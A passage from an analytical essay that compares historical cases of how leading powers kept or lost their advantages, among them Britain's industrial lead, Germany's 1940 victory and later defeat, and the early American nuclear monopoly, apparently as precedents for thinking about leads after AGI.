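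Novorossiysk hasn't been safe either. In August 2026, President Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian missiles and drones had hit the naval base there overnight (ABC News, *An overnight Ukrainian blitz damages Russia's Black Sea naval stronghold, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). Ukraine struck again in September, and its government said that drones had hit several warships, including one that carries Kalibr cruise missiles (RFE/RL, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Warships And Oil Terminal In Novorossiisk*, 2026). Gossrow, in *Long Neptune Strike* (2026), credits a new Ukrainian cruise missile with heavy damage to several ships.

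Some of these are wartime claims by one side, and sea drones may have played little part in the latest raids. Boats seem to have driven the fleet out of its main base, and longer-range weapons have since reached it at the next one. Ukraine has denied Russia much of the sea but has not gained control of it, since Russia can still fire missiles from its Black Sea Fleet.

### The five case questions

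Britain is the incumbent in the first two columns and Russia in the third. The challengers are France, Germany and Ukraine.

| Question | Ironclads | Dreadnoughts | Black Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | 2 to 1 under sail, but only 58 to 49 in wooden steamships | The world's largest fleet and shipbuilding industry | A whole fleet against almost nothing |
| What did the challenger bring? | Armoured steamships with shell guns | Money for three, then four, big ships a year, after Britain had made the old ones obsolete | Explosive boats, and then longer-range drones and missiles |
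| How fast could others copy it? | About three years for the ships, ten or more for steel and guns | Three to five years, with Germany as the copier | Within three years, but with few targets to use it on |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Yes, because no war came | Yes, eight years | Some, and it used it mostly to move its ships away |
| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Gone in 1862, back to about 2 to 1 by 1864 | Nearly gone in 1909, then 45 to 26 by 1914 | Shrank a great deal and hasn't recovered |

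## Britain's industrial lead and its loss

Britain built more dreadnoughts than Germany before 1914, although the German economy was slightly larger by 1913. Britain's industrial lead had lasted about a century. It ended without a military defeat, while British factory output was still growing.

### How big the lead was

In 1750 Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods, while China and India together made more than half. By 1880 Britain made 23%. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares of world manufacturing, in per cent:

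| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 13.2 |

By 1913 Britain's share had fallen to 13.6% and the American share had reached 32%, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *Industrialization* (2014). These figures are Paul Bairoch's estimates, and the earliest must be partly guesswork.

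Britain's share of manufacturing fell because its rivals grew faster. Macmillan shows that Britain rose from 87 in 1880 to 115 in 1913 on an index that sets British manufacturing per person in 1900 at 100. Over the same years the United States rose from 38 to 126 and Germany from 25 to 85. The United States took the lead in total manufacturing by 1900 because it had far more people, although it still made about 30% less per person than Britain.

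Some writers on AI treat Britain as a precedent for a very large jump. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which asks that question about the period after AGI, states that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* implies these shares, in per cent:

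| Year | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 1700 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 1820 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 1870 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| 1913 | 8.3 | 19.1 | 8.8 |

Britain's share of world output rose eightfold if the count starts in 1500, long before the industrial revolution, but it only roughly tripled from 1700 to 1870. Its share of world manufacturing grew about twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, but manufacturing is only part of an economy. Forethought applies the factor of eight to the United States and gets 72% of world output. A factor of three would give about 50%.

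### The bans on machines and emigrants

Parliament tried for more than a century to keep British technology at home. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, lists the laws:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1695 | Banned the export of stocking-making machines |
| 1718 | Banned the recruiting of skilled workers to go abroad |
| 1749, 1774, 1781, 1782 | Extended the textile laws |
| 1785, 1786 | Covered the metal trades, then paper, glass, pottery and leather equipment |
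| 1799 | Banned the recruiting of coal miners to go abroad |
| 1824 | Let skilled workers emigrate |
| 1843 | Let manufacturers export machinery freely |

By the 1780s the ban covered parts, models and plans as well as whole machines, as an official notice in The Gazette explained.

Skilled workers left Britain despite the laws against it. John Holker, a Catholic born near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades recruiting English workmen for the French government and collecting samples and tools. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes several of the British laws as a response to such efforts. But an emigrant could lie about his trade. When American customs officers asked a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he answered with a line of poetry excusing oath-breakers, which they wrote down.

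A parliamentary committee concluded in 1824 that no law could stop a determined artisan from leaving. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the committee also found that the laws against leaving kept some artisans abroad, because they wrongly thought they would be punished at home.

Machine exports were nearly as hard to stop. Exporters took machines apart and shipped pieces that were legal on their own. According to Hansard, one witness boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle that way. Others used the busy trade between British ports as cover. If customs officers seized some of the parts, the owner could buy them back for almost nothing, because nobody else wanted them, and then export them. The list of banned machines also covered mostly old designs and missed the newest ones.

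Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, reported in a book reposted by HackerNoon that insuring smuggled machinery cost 30 to 40% of the machinery's value.

In August 1843, William Gladstone, the minister for trade, asked Parliament to end the ban on exporting machinery, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons*. He estimated that foreign manufacturers paid 20 to 30% more than British ones for machines of the same quality. If they could buy British machines legally, they would save only 5 to 10% after paying for transport and import duties. Machinery made up about 5% of the value of the finished goods, so the ban raised foreigners' costs by a quarter to a half of one per cent.

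Britain's restrictions on machinery exports were helping to create competitors. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838. When Britain began to license some exports, Belgian machine makers complained that they were losing business.

Gladstone was arguing for repeal of the ban, but Lord Stanhope thought the government could enforce it by requiring machine makers to report their buyers. Customs officials, however, had called the law unworkable since 1824, and Jeremy reached much the same conclusion from the government's own records.

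### A lead that outlasted its secrets

Britain's share of world manufacturing doubled between 1830 and 1860, while the bans were failing and after they ended. Foreigners could get the machines, but using them wasn't always profitable. Crafts cites the economic historian Robert Allen's estimates that buying a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning yarn, in the 1770s returned 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and less than zero in India. Wages were lower in France and India, so the labour the jenny saved was worth less, and in France the machine also cost more to buy.

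Britain kept its lead in cotton long after other countries had learned its methods. Lancashire had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in 1850 and still had 46% in 1903, although its wages were six times Japan's and nine times China's. Crafts attributes this to the industry's concentration in one place, where mills had suppliers, skilled workers and marketing experts nearby and learned from one another. Each new mill made the district a better place for the next one, a kind of feedback missing from the song experiments.

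Crafts also thinks that such strong districts made it harder for new industries to become successful exporters. Britain kept its lead in cotton until the First World War but lost it in manufacturing as a whole.

### Why a leader might keep the old technology

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, showed how a country's early success can cause it to lose its lead, even if none of its firms makes a mistake. Their model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal numbers of workers who are equally good at producing food. Each country gets better at manufacturing with practice, and what one firm learns spreads to every other firm in its own country but not abroad. Consumers spend a share μ of their income, more than half, on manufactures.

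Suppose μ is 60%. Britain has a large early advantage and makes all the manufactures, while America grows all the food. British workers then earn 60% of the world's income and American workers 40%, so

British wage / American wage = μ / (1 − μ) = 1.5

Only British workers get any practice at manufacturing, so their advantage keeps growing, though more slowly as the technology matures.

Now a new technology appears that will eventually be better but is worse for beginners. Say that an experienced British worker makes 10 units a day with the old technology, and a beginner in either country makes 8 with the new one. A British firm that switched would lose a fifth of its output and still pay the same wages. An American firm would get 80% of the British output for 67% of the British wage, so its goods would be about 17% cheaper. America therefore starts manufacturing. In general it does so if

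(beginner's output with the new technology) / (British output with the old) > (1 − μ) / μ

which in this example is two thirds.

American workers then improve with practice, and they overtake the British when they make more than 10 units a day. When they make more than 15, America produces all the manufactured goods and Britain grows the food. A later technology could reverse the positions again.

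British firms could foresee the loss of Britain's lead and still not switch to a new technology. The experience one firm gains with it helps competitors just as much, so each firm prefers to keep using the old technology while it is cheaper. A government that cared about the whole country's future would have more reason to pay for the switch.

Brezis and colleagues give the example of the eighteenth-century Dutch, who were rich, had high wages and led in shipping and banking. Cotton spinning therefore didn't attract them, and the poorer English took it up. Germany's challenge to Britain may fit this pattern too, since Germany was also the poorer country.

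America doesn't fit the low-wage explanation well, because its wages weren't lower. By Crafts's figures, wages in Philadelphia were 50% higher than in England in about 1780. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* reports that American industrial workers were already 50% more productive than British ones in 1870 and twice as productive by the First World War.

The United States and Germany overtook Britain in income per person, and Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, attributes much of this to their workers moving out of farming later than Britain's. Britain had already made most of that move by 1851, when fewer than a quarter of its workers were in agriculture.

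### New industries or wide adoption

Brezis and colleagues suggested in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States. Japan did not overtake it, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has used that outcome to test two explanations of how economic leadership passes from one country to another.

Ding (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, describes the standard explanation, in which a country pulls ahead by dominating innovation in a new, fast-growing industry, or "leading sector", and taking monopoly profits from it. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. These technologies, such as the steam engine, keep improving, have uses in many industries and work well with other inventions. On his account, the country that spreads such a technology most widely becomes the leader, even if another country invented it.

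If leading sectors matter most, the gains should come soon after a breakthrough and mostly in a few industries, but if general-purpose technologies matter most, they should take decades and show up in many industries. The two explanations also have different implications for education, because a country that wants to spread a technology widely needs many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones.

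Ding compared the explanations in three cases and found that wide adoption explained them better.

| Case | Leading-sector explanation | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution | Profits from cotton textiles | Use of iron across many industries, with a large supply of skilled mechanics |
| America and Germany overtake Britain | Dominance of new industries such as chemicals | America's spread of manufacturing with interchangeable parts, with many mechanical engineers |
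| Japan's challenge to America | Japan's dominance in making key computing technology | America's wider use of computers, with more people trained in computing |

Crafts's evidence supports the view that Britain industrialised slowly. Steam power added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1800. Its contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13% of British workers in 1851.

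Japan is Ding's most useful case because the two explanations predict different results. By Maddison's figures, its economy was 11% of the size of America's in 1950 and 35% in 1973. Its leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, so on the leading-sector explanation Japan should have overtaken America. Instead it stopped catching up in the 1990s, and in 1998 its economy was again 35% of the size of America's. Ding points out that computers spread faster through the American economy than through Japan's, and that the gap widened in the 1990s. In terms of the leapfrogging model, the leader adopted the new technology more readily than the challenger.

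Three cases can't settle the question. Japan also had a stock market and property crash at the start of the 1990s, so it's hard to tell how much of the stall was due to slow adoption of computers.

### Leads that lasted for centuries

Some differences in technology last much longer than Britain's lead did. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500 in the territories of more than 100 modern countries. They checked 12 technologies, including writing, wheeled vehicles and iron tools, for the two earlier dates and 24 for 1500. They averaged the results within each sector, such as transport or warfare, and then across sectors to give each country a score from 0 to 1.

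"Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?" found that a country's technology score in 1000 BC predicted its score in AD 0, which in turn predicted its score in 1500. The 1500 score predicted both income and use of technology today, even after controlling for continent and geography. The direct link between the 1000 BC score and modern income wasn't robust.

Comin and colleagues think old technology persists because it makes new technology cheaper to adopt. Clockmakers' skills, for example, later helped people make precise machinery for factories. Some countries may instead have always had better conditions, such as better institutions. To separate the two explanations, they compared sectors within each country. Sectors that had been relatively advanced tended to stay so, and a cause that affects all of a country's sectors equally can't explain that.

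The researchers acknowledge that their data are crude. A technology counts as present whether a few people used it or everyone did. The most advanced culture inside a country's modern borders stands for the whole country, which tends to make large countries look more advanced than they were. The results don't prove that old technology caused modern wealth.

The link to modern income is much stronger when the scores are based on where people's ancestors lived rather than where people live now. The United States then gets a high score for 1500 because many of its people descend from Europeans. America's overtaking of Britain hardly counts against persistence in this study, because both countries have technologically advanced ancestries. The scores are therefore better at predicting which populations will be rich than which rich country will lead. There are large exceptions even among populations.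 For example, China and India's combined share of world manufacturing fell from 57% in 1750 to 5% in 1913.

### The five case questions

Britain is the incumbent in the first column and the United States in the second.

| Question | Britain against America and Germany | America against Japan |
|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | 20% of world manufacturing in 1860, against 7% and 5% | An economy nine times as large in 1950 |
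| What did the challenger bring? | Larger populations and, in America, more productive factories | Fast-growing industries that made computing technology |
| How fast could others copy it? | Machines within years, despite the bans, but the skills to use them widely over decades | Computers quickly, but their use across the economy slowly |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Yes, decades, but established firms often had little reason to change | Yes, decades, and it adopted computers faster |
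| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Grew until about 1880, then gone by 1900 in total manufacturing | Shrank for decades, then held from the 1990s |

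## Germany's victory in 1940 and its defeat by 1945

Britain's industrial lead took decades to disappear, but in 1940 France, with Britain at its side, lost a campaign in six weeks to Germany, which had about as many men and far fewer guns. Five years later Germany was in ruins, and the side with more resources had won. Because Germany fought in much the same way in 1941 as in 1940, the war is a rare chance to see why one innovation beat some opponents and not others.

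### What each side had in May 1940

| | Allies | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 3.3 million | 3.35 million |
| Divisions | 144 | 141 |
| Guns | 13,974 | 7,378 |
| Tanks | 3,383 | 2,445 |
| Aircraft | Under 3,000 | About 5,600 |

The figures for divisions, guns and tanks come from *Vergleich der Streitkräfte am Angriffstag (4. Mai 1940)* (2015), a chart by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, that draws on the official German history of the war. The other figures are rougher. Historians' counts of divisions differ by several either way, and some historians find more Allied tanks. Chris Intel Corner (2013), a history blog, cites the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's count of 4,204 Allied tanks, which includes 330 British tanks still on their way to France.

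German tanks weren't better, either. Most were light models, including the Panzer I, which carried only two machine guns, and the Panzer II, which had a 20 mm gun. Many Allied tanks had guns of 37 mm or more. Germany's one clear advantage was in the air, partly because Britain kept many of its fighters at home.

The Allies' lead was larger in economic output than in weapons. According to Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998), Britain and France, with their empires, produced about 2.4 times as much as Germany and Austria in 1938, but Germany spent 23% of its national income on its armed forces in 1939 and Britain only 15%. The Allies had resources that they hadn't yet turned into armies, so they planned for a long war. France planned to defend for at least two years and then attack. British planners expected a three-year war, and neither country worked out in detail how it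 would end.

In a memorandum of October 1939, quoted in a critical essay on Frieser's work in Quarterly Review, Hitler similarly warned that a long war would threaten Germany's supplies of food and raw materials and might bring other countries in against it. He wanted to attack in the west while the Soviet Union was still neutral.

### The thrust through the Ardennes

Maurice Gamelin, the French general who commanded the Allied armies, expected the main attack to come through central Belgium. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, argues that Gamelin's plan had lost the campaign before it began. Gamelin was preoccupied with matching Germany's number of divisions. If he advanced into Belgium as soon as the Germans did, he could add 22 Belgian divisions to his own, and if he reached the Netherlands, another 10 Dutch ones. By Shuster's count, he succeeded, with 151 Allied divisions facing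 135 German ones.

Gamelin gave up his reserve to link up with the Dutch. An earlier version of his plan had kept much of the French Seventh Army near Reims, from where it could have reached any part of the front. In March 1940 he assigned all of it to the far northern end of the line. His subordinate General Georges objected that the Germans might attack in the centre instead, but Gamelin overruled him.

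Germany originally planned to attack almost exactly where Gamelin expected. Hitler thought this too predictable and took up an idea from General Erich von Manstein, which the army staff then adapted.

1. On 10 May, one group of German armies attacked the Netherlands and northern Belgium. The best French and British troops rushed north to meet it.
2. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south. The French held this sector weakly because they trusted the forest and the river Meuse behind it to slow any attacker down.
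3. On 13 May the Germans crossed the Meuse near Sedan and Dinant. Aircraft bombed the French defenders for hours beforehand, doing work for which an army would normally have needed much more artillery.
4. The next day General Heinz Guderian, who led the tanks at Sedan, turned west without waiting for the infantry. His corps reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

Concentration mattered most, as Lanchester's square law suggests. At Sedan the Germans had overwhelming numbers even though they had no more divisions overall than the Allies. The troops who could have restored the balance were 240 kilometres away, already fighting in Belgium.

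The Allies might still have recovered if they had reacted quickly. German tanks had radios, as Guderian had insisted, so their crews could change direction together during a battle, while many French tanks had none. German officers also followed a tradition called Auftragstaktik, in which a superior sets the goal and leaves the method to the subordinate. Gamelin had no alternative plan, and by the time his commanders had improvised a response to one German position, the tanks had moved on. According to The New York Review of Books, General Erwin Rommel's division took 10,000 prisoners on 16 and 17 May and lost one officer and forty men.

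Losses over the whole campaign were far higher. France lost about 124,000 dead in six weeks. Germany lost 839 tanks in May and June, about a third of the number it had started with, and built only 2,200 in all of 1940.

### Was Blitzkrieg a plan?

"Blitzkrieg", or lightning war, usually means using tanks and aircraft together to break through at one point, fast enough to confuse the enemy, and then surround him. Frieser (2022), in *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, first published in 1995, argues that German leaders expected to fight for years, as in the First World War, and planned their army and economy accordingly. He disputes the common assumption that Germany had prepared for years to win wars by Blitzkrieg.

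Much of the evidence supports him. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, at first opposed Manstein's idea, and Guderian broke out from Sedan against Halder's instructions. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, the German high command temporarily lost control of the battle. The historian Geoffrey Wawro, in the interview *Success of the German Army*, calls the victory "almost accidental".

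Economic data support the same conclusion. By Harrison's figures, Germany was already spending 40% of its national income on the war in 1940 and 52% in 1941, about the same as Britain. This contradicts historians' earlier belief that Germany had geared its economy to a series of short wars and left civilian life largely alone until 1942 or later. A government that expected cheap, quick victories would have had little reason to spend so much.

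The critic in Quarterly Review replies that success on this scale can't have been luck. Guderian had set out the main ideas in a book in 1937, the army had trained its officers to seize opportunities, and Hitler's memorandum of October 1939 called for massed breakthroughs at weak points. On this view, the system was meant to produce acts like Guderian's disobedience at Sedan.

The two positions are compatible if one concerns battles and the other concerns wars. Germany had worked out how to win a battle quickly, but not how to win a war through a series of such battles. The German leadership adopted that second idea after France fell, when it decided that it could defeat the Soviet Union in a few months. Frieser calls the French campaign an improvised success and the Russian one "planned but unsuccessful".

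### How likely was the German victory?

Frieser thinks that British and French leaders had good reason to be confident in May 1940, and that many German generals had good reason to fear disaster. When the Germans tested the Ardennes plan in war games that February, Guderian proposed crossing the Meuse on the fifth day of the campaign. Halder thought the army would need nine or ten days, because the infantry and artillery had to catch up first. In May, the tanks crossed on the fourth day.

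The German army took war games seriously. Staffs picked the director for his ability rather than his rank and wanted every scenario to leave room for surprise (Vego 2012). The games could show planners what might go wrong, but not how likely it was. Staff studies could also predict the long-run outcome correctly but be wrong about what would happen next. In 1938 General Ludwig Beck, Halder's predecessor, concluded that attacking Czechoslovakia would bring in France, Britain and perhaps the United States and end in catastrophe for Germany. Hitler took the country without a war, and Germany's catastrophic defeat came in 1945.

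A more formal estimate exists for the next campaign, the Battle of Britain in the summer and autumn of 1940. Wood and his colleagues at the University of York used weighted bootstrapping. They built thousands of alternative battles by drawing days at random from the real one and putting each day back after it was drawn, so some days occurred more than once and others never. To test a change in tactics, they made days with similar tactics more likely to be drawn.

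"Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain" estimates that the Germans would have done much better if they had started earlier and concentrated on bombing airfields. If Britain's actual chance of winning was 50%, these two changes would have cut it to less than 10%. If it was 98%, they would have cut it to 34%. The method can't determine which starting figure is right, and it only resamples days that actually occurred. A German victory in the air also wouldn't have provided the ships to cross the Channel against the Royal Navy. Even so, the size of the effect suggests that Britain's survival, on which much of the later Allied recovery depended, was not certain.

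### Output and weapons, 1939–1945

Germany's victories brought the Axis close to the Allies in resources, at least on paper. In 1942 the Axis powers, chiefly Germany, Italy and Japan, controlled territory that had produced about 43% of the two sides' combined output before the war.

The gains from conquest were smaller than they looked. Incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered, and France's output in 1944 was less than half its 1939 level. Germany extracted 30 to 40% of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poor farming regions of eastern Europe that Hitler had most wanted. France supplied as much food as all the occupied Soviet lands.

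Meanwhile the American economy nearly doubled. Harrison gives these estimates of each country's output, in billions of dollars at 1990 prices:

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 869 | 943 | 1,094 | 1,235 | 1,399 | 1,499 | 1,474 |
| Britain | 287 | 316 | 344 | 353 | 361 | 346 | 331 |
| Soviet Union | 366 | 417 | 359 | 274 | 305 | 362 | 343 |
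| Germany | 384 | 387 | 412 | 417 | 426 | 437 | 310 |
| Japan | 184 | 192 | 196 | 197 | 194 | 189 | 144 |
| Italy | 151 | 147 | 144 | 145 | 137 | 117 | 92 |

In 1938, the great powers that would be on the Allied side in 1942 produced 2.4 times as much as the Axis great powers. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, when Germany had France's economy at its disposal, and rose to 3.1 in 1944 and 5.0 in 1945.

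Output only helps in a war once a country turns it into weapons and soldiers. In 1940 the American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's, but the United States spent only 2% of its income on its military. Multiplying each country's output by the share spent on the military gives a rough estimate of war spending in 1990 prices. The United States spent about $19 billion in 1940, an eighth of Germany's $155 billion. The country took roughly two years to turn its larger economy into higher military spending. By 1942 it was spending $395 billion to Germany's $263 billion, and by 1943 about twice as much as Germany.

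Weapons production followed the same course. These are Harrison's figures in thousands, where "tanks" includes self-propelled guns:

| Country and weapon | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, tanks | 0.9 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 20.5 |
| Britain, tanks | 4.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Soviet Union, tanks | 4.8 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 29.0 |
| Germany, tanks | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Japan, tanks | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
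| United States, combat aircraft | 1.4 | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Britain, combat aircraft | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Soviet Union, combat aircraft | 8.2 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Germany, combat aircraft | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Japan, combat aircraft | 3.2 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 21.0 |

From 1942 to 1944 the Allies built 4.7 times as many tanks as the Axis and 2.6 times as many combat aircraft. Their lead in soldiers was smaller, at just under 2 to 1 in 1944.

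### What bought the time

The United States had an ocean on each side, so no Axis power could bomb its factories. The Channel stopped the German army from reaching Britain, but the country depended on imported food and fuel. Germany built 954 submarines during the war to cut off those supplies. The Allies gradually defeated them with escorts, radar, long-range aircraft and codebreaking, and in May 1943 heavy losses forced Germany to withdraw most of its submarines from the North Atlantic. Control of the sea also let the Allies trade with neutral countries in Latin America, while Germany and Italy were limited to overland trade with their neighbours.

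The Soviet Union had no sea to protect it, only its large territory. By 1942 Germany held land where about 37% of the Soviet population had lived in 1938, and Soviet output had fallen by a third in two years. Harrison points out that by every precedent the economy should have collapsed. Russia's economy had collapsed in the First World War, when Russia was also a poor country under heavy attack.

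Several things prevented this. In the second half of 1941, Soviet workers took apart about 1,500 large factories and moved them by rail to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia, beyond the reach of the German army. The government raised military spending from 17% of output in 1940 to 61% in 1942, the largest two-year shift by any great power. Harrison credits coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and a food collection system that stopped farmers from withholding grain from the towns. American and British aid also helped, especially later.

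In 1942 the Soviet Union built almost four times as many tanks as Germany, although its economy was only about two thirds the size. This was partly because it made a few standard models in very large numbers. German industry still relied on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product, so it made good weapons in small numbers.

### Did resources decide the war?

In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed planning at the American War Production Board, compared what each side had produced. *Resource mobilization for World War II*, an earlier paper by Harrison, quotes his judgment that "the cold figures" probably gave the essentials of the story as well as any longer account.

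Harrison largely agrees. He divides the war into two periods. Until late 1941 or early 1942, surprise, speed and better soldiers let Germany and Japan defeat richer opponents. After that the war became one of attrition, and size counted for more than skill. But he thinks military failures, not economic weakness, ended the first period. Germany and Japan failed to finish off enemies who were more willing to resist, and better at delaying defeat, than they had expected.

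The British historian Richard Overy gives that qualification more weight. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995) he writes that "no rational man in early 1942" would have guessed the outcome. According to his account, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, the Allies won because they turned their economic strength into effective fighting power and their people's moral energy into a will to win. Neither was automatic, since France had also belonged to the richer side and was defeated in 1940.

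*The Wages of Destruction* (2006), by the economic historian Adam Tooze, portrays Germany as a medium-sized economy, short of land, oil and foreign currency, that couldn't keep up with the United States. In Tooze's account, Hitler gambled early because he knew that his position would only get worse. This explains why Germany attacked when it did, and it fits the memorandum of October 1939 well. It doesn't show that the gambles had to fail, since the attack on France had succeeded.

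In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips Payson O'Brien argues that the war was won mainly in the air and at sea, not in the huge land battles that most accounts credit, such as Stalingrad and Kursk. According to O'Brien, the great powers other than the Soviet Union spent most of their production on the air and sea war, and the Allies destroyed more than half of the Axis's equipment before it reached a traditional battlefield, by bombing factories, sinking ships and cutting off fuel. Japan's output supports his argument, since from 1942 to 1944 it built 40,700 combat aircraft and only 2,400 tanks.

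Germany is harder to judge. Harrison assumes that two thirds of its ground and air weapons went to the eastern front, which gives the Soviet Union a 2 to 1 lead in aircraft production there. If only half of Germany's aircraft went east, the lead was 2.6 to 1. So if O'Brien is right that fewer German aircraft went east, the Soviet victory depended more on fighting elsewhere. Counting soldiers leads to a different conclusion, because most of the German army was in the east until 1944, and its worst losses came there.

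These historians disagree less about whether resources mattered than about what had to happen before they could matter. Goldsmith's figures cover a war that lasted long enough for factory output to affect the outcome, and Overy asks why it lasted that long.

### How the Allies learned to fight the same way

The basic idea was easy to copy. The United States set up an Armored Force in July 1940, within three weeks of the French armistice. The Soviet theorist Georgii Isserson finished a study of the new methods in June 1940, and the Red Army had been developing similar ideas of its own since the 1930s.

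None of this prevented the Soviet Union's defeats in 1941. Stalin had executed many of his senior officers, the army was still reorganising its tank units, and most of its tanks, like most French tanks, had no radios. Germany surrounded and captured whole armies, as it had in Belgium. The Red Army first surrounded a major German force in November 1942, when its tanks broke through weakly held sectors on both sides of Stalingrad and met behind the German Sixth Army four days later. That was 17 months after the invasion and two and a half years after Sedan.

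The western Allies took longer. American armoured troops did badly in their first big battle with the Germans, in Tunisia in February 1943. They made their own deep breakthrough in Normandy in the summer of 1944, four years after the fall of France.

The Allies also never copied everything. Harrison writes that the British and Americans failed to produce good tanks and made up for it with fast-moving, well-supplied infantry and excellent air support. He thinks that German and Japanese forces would have gone on winning to the end if the two sides had been equal in numbers. The British and Americans therefore built up a lead of about 3 to 1 on their fronts. (They were also working on an atomic bomb, but nobody could count on that.)

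Advances in weapons and production spread in both directions between Germany and the Allies. In 1941 German troops in Russia met tanks better than their own, and by 1943 Germany had designed tanks better than the Soviet models. It also began to adopt mass production in 1942 and 1943, and built almost five times as many tanks in 1944 as in 1941. By then the Allies were so far ahead that these gains made little difference.

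The defeated countries' economic setback was temporary. Income per person in Germany fell from 84% of the American level in 1938 to 45% in 1950, but West Germany had recovered to 79% by 1973. Japan rose from 20% to 66% between 1950 and 1973, far above its prewar level.

### Testing the knockout explanation

In both halves of the war, Germany's methods seem to have worked only when they defeated an opponent before it could mobilise its resources. Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands, Yugoslavia and Greece all fell within weeks. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States survived long enough to build more weapons than Germany.

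France fits this rule less well than it appears to. Its army had nearly five million men by September 1939, and it had eight more months to prepare. It wasn't short of guns or tanks when the attack came. The resources that arrived too late were mainly those of Britain, which had only ten divisions on the continent in May 1940, and the United States. The rule holds for the alliance as a whole, but France lost with most of its strength already in the field, much of it in the wrong place.

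Surviving the first attack wasn't always enough, either. China had more than three times the population of Japan's empire in 1938 and about 1.4 times its output. Japan invaded in 1937 but never conquered the whole country. This gave China time, but its economy collapsed and it never drove the Japanese out on its own. Harrison attributes this to poverty. Poor countries depend on farming, and when their factories switch to making weapons, they have little left to sell to farmers in exchange for food. The Soviet Union was almost as vulnerable and avoided collapse only through exceptional organisation.

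Geography may also explain part of the pattern. The countries that had time to mobilise were protected by an ocean, the Channel or a vast territory, which would have helped them whatever methods the enemy used. This explanation can't be tested directly, but the British army was defeated in France alongside the French army, and Britain could then rebuild its army because German tanks couldn't cross the Channel.

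A larger side therefore seems to have needed to survive the first attack, be able to turn its wealth into weapons, and learn how its enemy fought. France had the wealth and had used much of it, but it had only days to learn how Germany fought.

### The five case questions

In the first column, Britain and France are the incumbents and Germany is the challenger. In the second, the Allies of 1942 are the incumbents and the Axis is the challenger.

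| Question | France, 1940 | The wider war, 1941–45 |
|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | About even in men, nearly 2 to 1 in guns, and 2.4 to 1 in output with the empires | 2 to 1 in great-power output at its lowest, in 1941 |
| What did the challenger bring? | Massed tanks with radios, air support and officers free to act on their own | The same methods, plus conquered territory |
| How fast could others copy it? | Not within six weeks | Two and a half to four years for large armoured offensives |
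| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Eight months before the attack, but only days after it | Yes, thanks to the sea and Soviet territory |
| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Gone by June 1940 | Shrank until 1941, then grew to 3 to 1 by 1944 |

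## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

In 1945 the American economy was more than four times the size of the Soviet one, and the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In principle, it could have kept rivals from building their own by destroying their reactors and laboratories or threatening to. It had that option for about four years, and several prominent people urged it to act, but it never did.

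### Four years and six weeks

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2020) and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within a month.

Soviet physicists had been thinking about a bomb since 1939, but little came of this at first. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that in October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report that judged a bomb feasible. But the German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, so a small project began only a year later. In early 1945 it probably employed no more than about 1,000 people.

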